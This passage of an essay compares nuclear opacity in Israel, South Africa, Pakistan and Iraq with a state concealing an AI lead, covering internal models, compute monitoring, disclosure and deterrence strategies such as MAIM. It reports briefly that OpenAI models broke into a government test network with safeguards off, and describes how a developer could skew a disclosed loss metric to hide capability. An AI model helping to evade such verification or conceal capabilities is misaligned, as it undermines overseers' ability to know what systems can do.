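In October 1990 Bush refused to sign the certificate, and the United States stopped most aid to Pakistan and held back F-16 fighters that Pakistan had partly paid for. The policy changed because American intelligence analysts believed that Pakistan had recently made cores for nuclear bombs, which made a certificate harder to defend, and because the United States needed Pakistan less after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989.

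Pakistan kept silent about its bomb for almost eight more years, although it had already lost most of the aid that silence was meant to protect. It may have hoped to get the aid back, and a test would have brought further sanctions under the Glenn amendment. Silence also suited its rivalry with India, which had not declared itself a nuclear power either and had described its single explosion in 1974 as peaceful.

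India ended that arrangement by testing several weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton called Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and offered aid and aircraft if Pakistan did not test. Sharif was under heavy pressure at home, and Indian ministers had begun to speak more threateningly about Kashmir. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May.

Khan told The News (1998) that India had tried to call Pakistan's bluff. He wanted credit for the tests and so had reason to present them as necessary, but his explanation fits what Sundarji had said about Pakistan. Many Indians had never been sure that Pakistan's bomb worked. Once India had shown that its own did, they could have taken a decision by Pakistan not to test as a sign that its bomb didn't work. Israel has not had this problem, because its enemies have believed in its weapons for decades and none of them has tested a nuclear weapon.

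India and Pakistan still fought after openly testing nuclear weapons. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil in Kashmir, and the two countries fought a small war there. Declared nuclear weapons seem to do little to deter limited attacks in South Asia, just as Britain's did not deter Argentina from invading the Falklands.

### Did Saddam Hussein bluff?

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations kept economic sanctions in place until inspectors could confirm that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq destroyed its remaining stocks, but it destroyed some of them in secret and without documents, so it couldn't prove to inspectors later that the weapons were gone. South Africa, which was dismantling its bombs at about the same time, had an auditor.

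The usual explanation for Iraq's behaviour comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the American invasion of 2003. The group published its final report in 2004 under Charles Duelfer. Its section on Saddam's motives, *Regime Strategic Intent*, found that he had wanted to get the sanctions lifted and then rebuild his weapons, though he had no written plan to do so. He wanted them mainly because he feared Iran, and secondarily to match Israel and gain prestige among Arabs. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that his arsenal had kept the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991.

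According to the Duelfer report, Saddam had to show that he had disarmed to escape the sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to think that he might not have. He compared inspections to a blow on the wrist, which can disable a strong arm. The Spokesman-Review reported that after his capture, Saddam told FBI interrogator George Piro that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out.

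Historians who have worked through Iraq's captured records doubt that Saddam was bluffing. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War’s Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, writes that nobody has found a "deterrence by doubt" strategy in millions of pages. The Iraqi general who coined the phrase later withdrew it, saying that Saddam had never even hinted that he had the weapons. Iraq publicly denied having them for a decade, and in a closed meeting in the late 1990s Saddam told his own officials, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

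These historians explain Iraq's evasions in other ways:

- Saddam had put his most trusted security agency in charge of hiding weapons in 1991. Inspectors later wanted to investigate it, but the agency also protected him from coups, and he knew that American spies were working with the inspectors.
- Iraqi officials feared that every new admission would bring more punishment. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that further confessions made it less likely that the sanctions would end, but so did further denials. Saddam also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out his orders to cooperate.
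- By the late 1990s Saddam had decided that the United States would never let the sanctions end while he was in power. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on his recorded meetings, finds no new evidence that he was bluffing and puts most weight on this loss of hope.

The records make a deliberate policy of bluffing unlikely. Saddam may still have seen some advantage in the doubt and been in less of a hurry to remove it, which would fit what he told Piro. But he was a prisoner explaining a disastrous decision, and fear of Iran was a more dignified excuse than confusion. Duelfer's investigators also relied heavily on detainees, one of whom said Saddam never spoke openly of bluffing. Iraq therefore illustrates the effects of ambiguity well, but it is a poor example of a government choosing it.

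### How doubt helped to bring an invasion

The doubt about Iraq's weapons gave it little protection from Iran, if any. In April 2001 Iran fired more than 60 missiles at a camp of armed Iranian exiles inside Iraq. Iran did not invade, but Iraqi leaders themselves thought the Iranian army was in no condition to do so.

The doubt mattered far more in Washington. A rival that believes a weapon is unfinished, or an arsenal still small enough to destroy, may see a benefit in attacking soon. In the simple model, suspicion then increases *G*, the gain from an attack, as well as the expected loss. The United States did not think Iraq had a nuclear weapon yet, and was strong enough to accept the risk of a chemical attack on its troops.

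The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 made this worse for Iraq. The big power in Baliga and Sjöström's model attacks an armed opponent when its gain *a* is greater than *c* − *d*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 3 and the cost of fighting, *c*, is 10. The harm of leaving the opponent alone, *d*, is 5 if its leader is normal, but 15 if he is the "crazy" type who might arm terrorists. If the big power puts the chance of the crazy type at 10%, the expected harm is 6, and it holds back because 3 is less than 10 − 6. If it learns nothing new about the weapons but raises that chance to 30%, the expected harm is 8, and it attacks because 3 is greater than 10 − 8.

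Iraq's past lies also made innocent behaviour look guilty. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented intercepted messages in which Iraqi officers ordered men to clean a site before inspectors arrived. The captured records show the officers were worried about traces of an old programme. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions* recounts that by then Saddam had let the inspectors back in and was cooperating more fully, but few people in Washington believed him. He had expected nothing worse than air strikes, which, according to HeraldNet's *FBI notes*, he thought Iraq could absorb.

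Scholars disagree about whether doubt about Iraq's weapons was the main cause of the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides them into two schools. One thinks the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and its supposed links with terrorists. The other thinks it wanted to preserve American dominance and spread its political values. If the second school is right, the doubt mattered mostly because it helped to justify the war. Even so, the invasion would have been much harder to argue for if inspectors had declared Iraq disarmed.

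### The three cases beside Israel

| | Israel | South Africa | Pakistan before 1998 | Iraq before 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the capability real? | Yes, since 1967 | Yes, from 1979 to 1990–91 | Yes, perhaps since 1984 | No |
| How did others learn of it? | Intelligence, leaks and Vanunu | A satellite found its test site; it confessed in 1993 | Intelligence and hints by its own officials | They inferred it from past weapons and past lies |
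| Did a powerful patron accept the silence? | Yes, the United States since 1969 | Partly, the United States under Reagan | Yes, the United States until 1990 | No |
| Did suspicion invite attack? | Perhaps in 1967 | No | No known attack | Yes |

The United States tolerated these programmes less readily than the table may suggest. *Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) finds that it first tried to stop all three friendly states, Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, from getting the bomb. When that failed, it bargained for less, such as a promise not to test or not to announce the weapons. Rabinowitz thinks the understanding between Nixon and Golda Meir shaped the later bargains with South Africa and Pakistan. Israel's arrangement has lasted much longer than the other two. Pakistan's ended soon after the war in Afghanistan no longer made it useful.

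Iraq differs from the other cases in that it had no weapon and no patron, it had invaded two of its neighbours, and its most dangerous enemy was the strongest country in the world. With only four cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most. A real bomb might have saved Saddam in 2003, but he would still have been vulnerable until he had a usable one, as the Israeli raid on Osirak had shown in 1981. Israel went through a similar period in May 1967, when Egypt nearly attacked.

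A patron can help a country get through that period. The United States restrained Egypt in 1967, though to prevent a war and not to protect an Israeli bomb. It also had good reason to discourage an Indian attack on Pakistan while it was supplying the Afghan guerrillas through Pakistan. No country with comparable power was willing to protect Iraq.

Pakistan's experience is the most worrying for Israel if Iran ever builds a bomb. Pakistan stayed silent even after losing American aid, but broke that silence 17 days after India began testing. Israel would be under less pressure to prove that its weapons work, since Iranian leaders already speak of them as fact. But Israel's 1965 pledge would lapse once Iran had tested a bomb, and an Israeli government that stayed silent would have to explain to frightened voters why it was not responding.

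## What rivals can learn about an unacknowledged AI lead

Outsiders who studied the Israeli, South African and Pakistani bombs mostly wanted to know whether they existed. Anyone can use advanced AI, so rival governments already know it exists. They want to know how far ahead another country is, which is harder to find out because the most capable systems are often not on sale. An AI lead here means a state's advantage over rivals in the AI systems it can use, including unreleased ones.

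### Companies' models and states' leads

Israel's government owned Dimona and employed the people who worked there, whereas private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic own the leading American AI models. A company can be months ahead of its Chinese competitors without giving the American government any advantage, if foreign customers can use the same models as the government.

A state's own lead therefore consists mostly of things foreigners can't buy: the models that companies keep to themselves, and enough computer chips to run a great many copies of a model at once. The government still needs the companies' cooperation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group Apollo Research, mentions that AI companies may merge with government projects or come under partial state control. It also suggests a milder bargain, in which companies tell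 the government about their internal systems in return for energy and better security.

Without such a bargain, a government may know little more about its own country's lead than companies choose to tell it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside a company leaves none of the traces that a model on sale does, such as user reports, press coverage and tests by outside researchers. California's law requires developers to give officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them, and no independent party checks the summaries.

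### Models kept inside the company

Every model spends some time inside its company before release. Stix and colleagues expected companies to start holding models back more, because a model that can do AI research is worth most to its owner, which can use it to build the next model sooner. The company furthest ahead gains the most from doing this. Selling the model also shows competitors what it can do. Stix and colleagues thought some systems might never be released at all.

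Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests how much a company can gain this way. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, which they were using before its release. The median respondent estimated that it let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. The company notes that public tests can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development.

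The gap between internal and public models now seems to be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reported the worries of more than two dozen sources. Within an hour, the Chinese technology site IT之家 had published a detailed summary, *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026). According to the summary, both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones and are struggling to establish that these models are safe to release. Some people at the companies and in the wider field are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do, fear of accidents will lead to much the same secrecy that Stix and colleagues expected from competition.

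### Public models and published results

A rival can measure a released model by using it. Even so, observers disagree about how far Chinese models are behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The state-owned newspaper China Daily put the difference in performance at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures may all be defensible, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

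These estimates can't include models that outsiders have never seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best public American models are six months ahead of the best public Chinese ones. If American companies' internal models are five months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' are two months ahead of theirs, the true gap is nine months. The Chinese government can find out how far ahead its own companies' internal models are, but it has to guess how far ahead the American ones are.

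A single figure for the gap also doesn't show where a rival's ability comes from. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's output). American officials who know only a Chinese model's test score can't tell how far behind China would fall if they cut off those sources.

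Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model by publishing what it has done. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician who had worked with an unreleased version of Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model has helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Like a nuclear test, such a result demonstrates a capability without sharing it. But it sets only a lower bound on the model's ability, and only in one field. A rival worried about cyberattacks can learn something from a mathematical proof, but not whether the same model can break into its ministries' computer systems.

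### Chips and electricity

A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a reactor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips need about 130 megawatts of power, and suggests searching for secret projects by studying the electricity grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds satellite and infrared images and data centre suppliers' records. An underwater site, or training spread over many small sites, would be hard to find with these methods. A government could also power a site of this size without the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity.

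A rival can probably make a fair estimate of how many chips a country has, but it is much harder to work out from this how good the country's models are. Dimona's plutonium limits how many warheads Israel can have, but nobody knows the minimum computing that a given level of AI ability requires, and the amount developers now need keeps falling.

Outsiders can misjudge how much computation an AI developer uses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better training algorithms account for most of the recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates had typically been too high.

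An analyst who works from hardware has to estimate how much computing went into a model and how much ability that computing produced. Kaplan's figures undermine both estimates. If one country has four times as much computing as another, but the other's methods are five times as efficient, the country with fewer chips can train the better model. Differences of this size do occur. In September 2026, the startup Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the basic version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about one-fiftieth of the computing, at a cost of roughly half a million dollars. By comparison, analysts' estimates of the plutonium in each Israeli bomb differ by a factor of only two and a half.

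Kaplan's figure also means that a site for training such a model could be quite small. A rough calculation shows how small, assuming that each H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40% of its rated speed:

| H100 chips | Power needed | Time to carry out 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | About a month |
| 25,000 | 33 megawatts | About four months |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | About nine and a half months |

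The world already has roughly 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, so the smallest of these sites would not stand out. Newer chips would need less power. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a comment on LessWrong, calls this bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply points out that Kaplan described only "most" of the year's models, so the strongest may have used much more.

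If Anthropic used less computing than outsiders thought, some of the chips they had counted were doing something else. Those chips may have been serving customers, running experiments, or training a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. Outsiders can't tell which from the number of chips alone.

Chip counts can still help a rival rule out some countries as leaders, but they reveal little about how large the leader's advantage is. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improved methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A country without large clusters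 would therefore get less out of such methods, even if it stole them, and could run fewer copies of whatever it built.

Outsiders can estimate the maximum number of warheads Israel has, but they are less sure of the minimum. By contrast, published results show the minimum size of an AI lead, but nobody has a good way to estimate its maximum.

### Staff, leaks and espionage

People are probably a better source than satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists researchers, data centre operators, equipment sellers and air-conditioning technicians among those who might know about hidden computing. Many of these people change employers, and a researcher who joins a competitor brings knowledge of which methods worked. The paper also warns that today's AI chips are probably not secure against a determined government.

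Israel has had one leaker like Vanunu in sixty years, while Axios found more than two dozen people willing to talk about two companies' secret models. Their accounts are good evidence that stronger models exist, but less useful for measuring the lead. Phrases like "far stronger" don't give its size, and people who talk to reporters because they are alarmed may remember the most alarming examples. Vanunu, by contrast, supplied flow rates and the weights of plutonium buttons, which physicists could check against one another.

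A rival government that stole the model itself could measure the lead exactly, by running whatever tests it liked. Vanunu's photographs didn't give anyone a bomb, but a stolen AI model is a working copy for any government with the chips to run it, so the theft would also remove much of the lead. Stealing the training methods would have a similar effect, but more slowly, because the rival would still have to train a model.

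Intelligence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Analysts still use what Vanunu learned by 1985 to estimate Israel's arsenal, but a description of the best secret model in January may not help rivals assess the best one in June.

### What companies disclose

AI companies announce most of what they can do because they want customers and investors, and lately some have also wanted to persuade one another to slow down. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict text they have not seen before. Developers call the error in these predictions the loss, and lower is better. The loss measures the results of pretraining, the first and longest-established stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

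In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from this record that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The record covers 13 models, and the chart includes an internal one. Jakub Pachocki conceded that publishing it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures mattered more. Twelve days later, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve.

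A rival would learn less from these curves than it might seem:

- OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code. A rival without that code can't place its own models on the same chart.
- The loss leaves out the later stages of training, in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied open-weight models whose pretraining loss was the same. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. If this holds for secret models too, a company could improve a good deal without its published curve moving.
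- A company could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z", which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text. They were discussing limits on AI development, but the same trick would let a company hide a lead while appearing to disclose it.

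Companies are also more willing to publish results than methods. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could "accelerate other AI developers". This was partial disclosure, with an outsider vouching for what the public couldn't see, and Israel has never allowed anything like it at Dimona.

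Some people want companies to disclose much more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI itself is doing, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing between uses. If a rival believed the computing figures, they would help to show whether uncounted chips are training a secret model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would forbid a company to use its latest model to help build a new one until the latest model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Under such a rule, a company could keep a model secret only by giving up its most valuable use, which is helping to build the next model.

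### What governments disclose

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests American companies' models and publishes many of the results. In December 2026, its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described how two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. A hostile government that had only bought access to the models could therefore learn more about their ability to attack networks from the report than from using them.

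The United States government has been much more secretive about its own arrangements. In the summer of 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before their release, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had not published the text. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, asked for the documents and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government agreed to a narrower request in September, then declined to produce the key documents.

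Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The records included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials cited the exemption for classified national security information as one of the grounds for withholding it. The group had also asked which "trusted partners" take part and what legal authority the government relies on.

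The Chinese government's practice is harder to describe because outsiders have less information, but what they can see looks more like advertising than opacity. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and China Daily presented the 3% gap as the smallest on record. A country that is behind has good reason to publicise how quickly it is catching up. Chinese companies may well have stronger unreleased models, but no report like the Axios one indicates how strong they are.

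### Whether any state now practises AI opacity

No state appears to follow a policy like Israel's on AI. The American case comes closest, since many people believe that companies there have powerful unreleased models, and the government won't publish its rules for reviewing new ones. But the companies confirm that such models exist, and one has put its own on a chart. The government does not pretend to have no view on whether they exist. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a standard statement about AI like Israel's promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons.

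Governments may also have their own secret AI systems for military or intelligence work. If they do, this is ordinary secrecy as long as other governments do not believe the systems exist.

To copy Israel, the American government would have to stop companies from releasing their best models or describing what those models can do, and its own officials would have to decline to comment. It would also need rules for employees, perhaps as strict as Israel's rules for people who have worked at Dimona. The companies would lose sales, and allies such as Britain would have to stop publishing test results. Rivals would probably keep believing in the lead for a while because of the last public models and whatever leaked. But that evidence would be less durable than a stock of plutonium, and after a year or two without anything new, they might reasonably wonder whether the lead still existed.

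## Whether a suspected AI lead would deter

Suppose the United States copies Israel's opacity, and other governments go on believing that it has AI well beyond anything they can buy. The suspected lead would deter one of those governments from blockading an American ally's ports only if it made that government expect to lose too much by doing so.

### What a rival would fear

The most immediate threat is a cyberattack on the rival's power grid, banks or armed forces. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also mention "wonder weapons" and expertly designed influence campaigns. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think speed matters more than any particular weapon, because a state with far better AI could keep fielding breakthroughs before anyone else.

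The effects of an AI lead are harder to picture than a nuclear explosion. Hiroshima and some two thousand later tests have shown what a nuclear weapon does, so a general can map the part of a city it would destroy. The damage from a cyberattack can't be mapped in advance, because it depends on software flaws that the rival doesn't know it has. The power might fail for an afternoon or for a month. The effects of faster research are even less clear. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, expects many of its advantages to take years to become tangible, since scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the resulting products (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). So a government planning a blockade for next spring may not worry much about weapons that its enemy has yet to invent.

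Some people fear that AI could give one state a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to prevail in every kind of contest indefinitely. To gain that advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, the state would have to be able to disarm the rival or block its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will make this possible. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nobody could test a disarming attack under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, randomly vary its routines and disconnect its weapons from outside networks.

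If Fearon is right, the United States would risk nuclear retaliation if it used AI to threaten China or Russia with ruin. It also has little need to make such threats, because its own nuclear weapons already deter the worst attacks. An AI lead would have to deter smaller attacks, such as blockades and raids, which nuclear weapons have mostly failed to prevent.

### The model applied to AI

In the simple model, an adversary attacks if its gain *G* is greater than *p* × *q* × *L*. For an AI lead, *p* is the rival's belief that the other side's AI can do the damage in question. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the blockade would gain the rival 10, the chance *q* of an AI-assisted reply is 0.3, and the loss *L* from that reply is 50. Shutting down a port's computers does less damage than destroying a city, so *L* is a twentieth of the figure used earlier for a nuclear reply to an invasion.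 A government would also be readier to do it, so *q* is six times the earlier figure.

If the rival's belief is 0.4, its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.3 × 50 = 6, and it goes ahead with the blockade. If its belief is 0.9, the expected loss is 13.5, and it holds back. The rival's decision changes when its belief reaches about 0.67. In the nuclear example, the invasion became worthwhile only when belief fell below 0.2. A suspected bomb can therefore deter a rival that seriously doubts it exists, but an AI lead needs to be fairly well established before it deters anyone.

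Even a firm belief that a rival leads in AI may not deter a government. As with Saddam Hussein and American nuclear threats, only the risk added by acting counts, and governments already break into one another's networks in peacetime. If the blockade raises the chance of a damaging AI-assisted attack by only 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 4.5 even at a belief of 0.9.

### Why belief may stay in the middle

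A rival has to judge the size of an AI lead from chip counts, leaks and published results, none of which measures it well.

Governments have already misjudged each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information about their progress. Rivals who know this have reason to discount both encouraging and alarming reports.

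The leader can't settle the matter just by announcing its lead. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) argues that an adversary would probably disbelieve a bare claim that someone could switch off its missiles. The adversary would want proof, and a government with a policy of opacity like Israel's would not provide any.

Fear may, however, lead a rival to believe in a larger lead than the evidence supports. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. A rival that reasons this way may count every unreleased model in California as a US government capability, including models that no official has used.

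### The case for silence

A public display can provoke a competitor that had been taking its time. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of Sputnik. The United States knew in 1957 that the Soviet Union was working on a satellite, but President Eisenhower was not rushing the American one. After the Soviet launch that October, he made it a priority, and the United States put its first satellite in orbit within four months.

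Some capabilities also stop working once the other side knows about them. A tank is still useful after the enemy has seen it, but a method of breaking into the enemy's missile controls may be worthless once the enemy finds and repairs the flaw. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long call these "clandestine capabilities" and describe the dilemma they create. A government that reveals such a capability may lose it, while one that hides it gets no political benefit from it.

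They think the choice to reveal or conceal a capability depends mainly on whether the government has other ways of doing the same thing and how easily the adversary could respond. Long illustrated this with submarines in the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It had few other ways of getting such good warning of a major war and expected the Soviets to find a remedy easily, so it kept this ability secret. A spy ring in the US Navy told Moscow anyway. The Soviets built longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay close to home.

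By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of this ability, and they believed Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter submarines even if the Soviets knew why they needed them. This time admirals talked about it openly, including to Congress. One former official said they had wanted to "show the Soviets the mountain", meaning the American industrial strength that Moscow would have to match.

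An AI lead includes some capabilities that a rival could quickly counter if it learned of them and others that it couldn't. If a government uses a model to find a flaw in the software of a rival's air defences, it should say nothing, because the rival could fix the flaw in days and the flaw may be irreplaceable. A rival that learns only of the model's general skill at finding flaws still doesn't know where they are, and securing all its software could take years unless it has similar AI to help. Britain revealed a general skill of this kind when it published its tests of OpenAI's models.

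The simple model also covers this choice. Suppose a demonstration raises the rival's belief from 0.4 to 0.9, but the rival then repairs its networks and cuts its possible loss from 50 to 30. Its expected loss is 8.1, still too little to prevent the blockade. If the repairs cut the possible loss only to 40, the expected loss is 10.8, which is enough to prevent it.

A government can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, while feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA knew of no Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020) adds in *Article Review 145* that complete secrecy also has a military drawback, because a weapon that its users can't practise with under realistic conditions may fail when they need it.

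Green and Long support secrecy about particular methods, but they give much less support to an official silence like Israel's. They disagree with earlier scholars mainly in thinking that a state can benefit from revealing secret capabilities during a long peacetime rivalry, which fairly describes American relations with China.

Vagueness about how a government would respond is easier to defend than vagueness about its capabilities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that the United States develop a strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing AI models or attacking data centres. Officials would have a detailed and largely classified policy on how to respond, while the public version would be short and "deliberately less specific". Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear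 weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. In both cases the vagueness concerns *q*, and the adversary does not doubt that the United States could hurt it.

### Leads that fade and demands nobody can state

An AI lead of a few months might disappear before a rival's analysts had finished measuring it. A leader that didn't declare its lead would have to keep renewing both the lead and its rivals' belief in it.

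Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive step to be "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A country that got there a few months early might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". But a rival that believes this has a strong reason to act before the lead becomes permanent, so the belief makes a suspected lead more dangerous to its owner as well as more impressive.

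A vague threat is also no use for compellence, because it can't support a specific demand. If the rival had already blockaded the ports, Washington could demonstrate the threat privately, perhaps by cutting the power to a naval base for an hour. But Long argues that unless Washington then secures a lasting settlement, the rival can back down, repair the flaws the demonstration revealed and return to the dispute two years later.

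Silence would also protect a country leading in AI less than it protected Israel. Under the 1969 understanding, Israel's silence helped it get American arms and stay outside the NPT with little penalty. No comparable treaty forbids a country to lead in AI or makes its allies object when it does. Silence might spare rival leaders from having to respond in front of their own public, as Israel's may have spared Egypt's, but Chinese leaders seem willing to spend heavily on AI without an American announcement. An international agreement to limit AI would give the leading country a new reason to stay quiet, but only because its hidden systems might then break the rules.

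If a government wants to deter, showing its general abilities while hiding its particular methods seems better than staying silent. The case is less clear if the government also wants to avoid being attacked.

### Sabotage before the lead is complete

Doubt about Iraq's weapons helped to bring an invasion in 2003, and a suspected AI lead could have a similar effect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made this danger the basis of a strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. They argue as follows:

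1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Other powerful states will see this coming and won't trust promises of good behaviour.
3. They can do something about it, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage.
4. They will therefore disable any project that seems close to giving a rival a monopoly.
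5. Since every state can expect this, none will dare to try for one.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals could begin by spying and covertly interfering with a model's training, then turn to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. The name imitates "mutual assured destruction", in which a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack. Under MAIM, the countries that are behind deter the leader by threatening to strike first, before it has finished building the system.

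In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. This is the only such attack so far, and it had nothing to do with stopping a superintelligence project.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce the danger by telling each other which projects would provoke sabotage and by allowing some inspection. A state that stayed silent about its lead would do neither. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily protected race would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation".

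Most of their critics accept that a suspected lead could be dangerous, but doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

Arnold thinks the United States and China would see too little of each other's work. American analysts might see China buying huge numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They might also miss a new training method that mattered. Each government would know that the other might strike by mistake, which would give both a reason to strike first.

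David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has similar doubts. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that nobody could monitor the proposed red lines and that sabotage might not stop a determined government.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues object that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They foresee "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Better security could make matters worse, because if developers learned to keep out spies and hackers, missiles would be the only threat left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this "a dangerously unstable situation".

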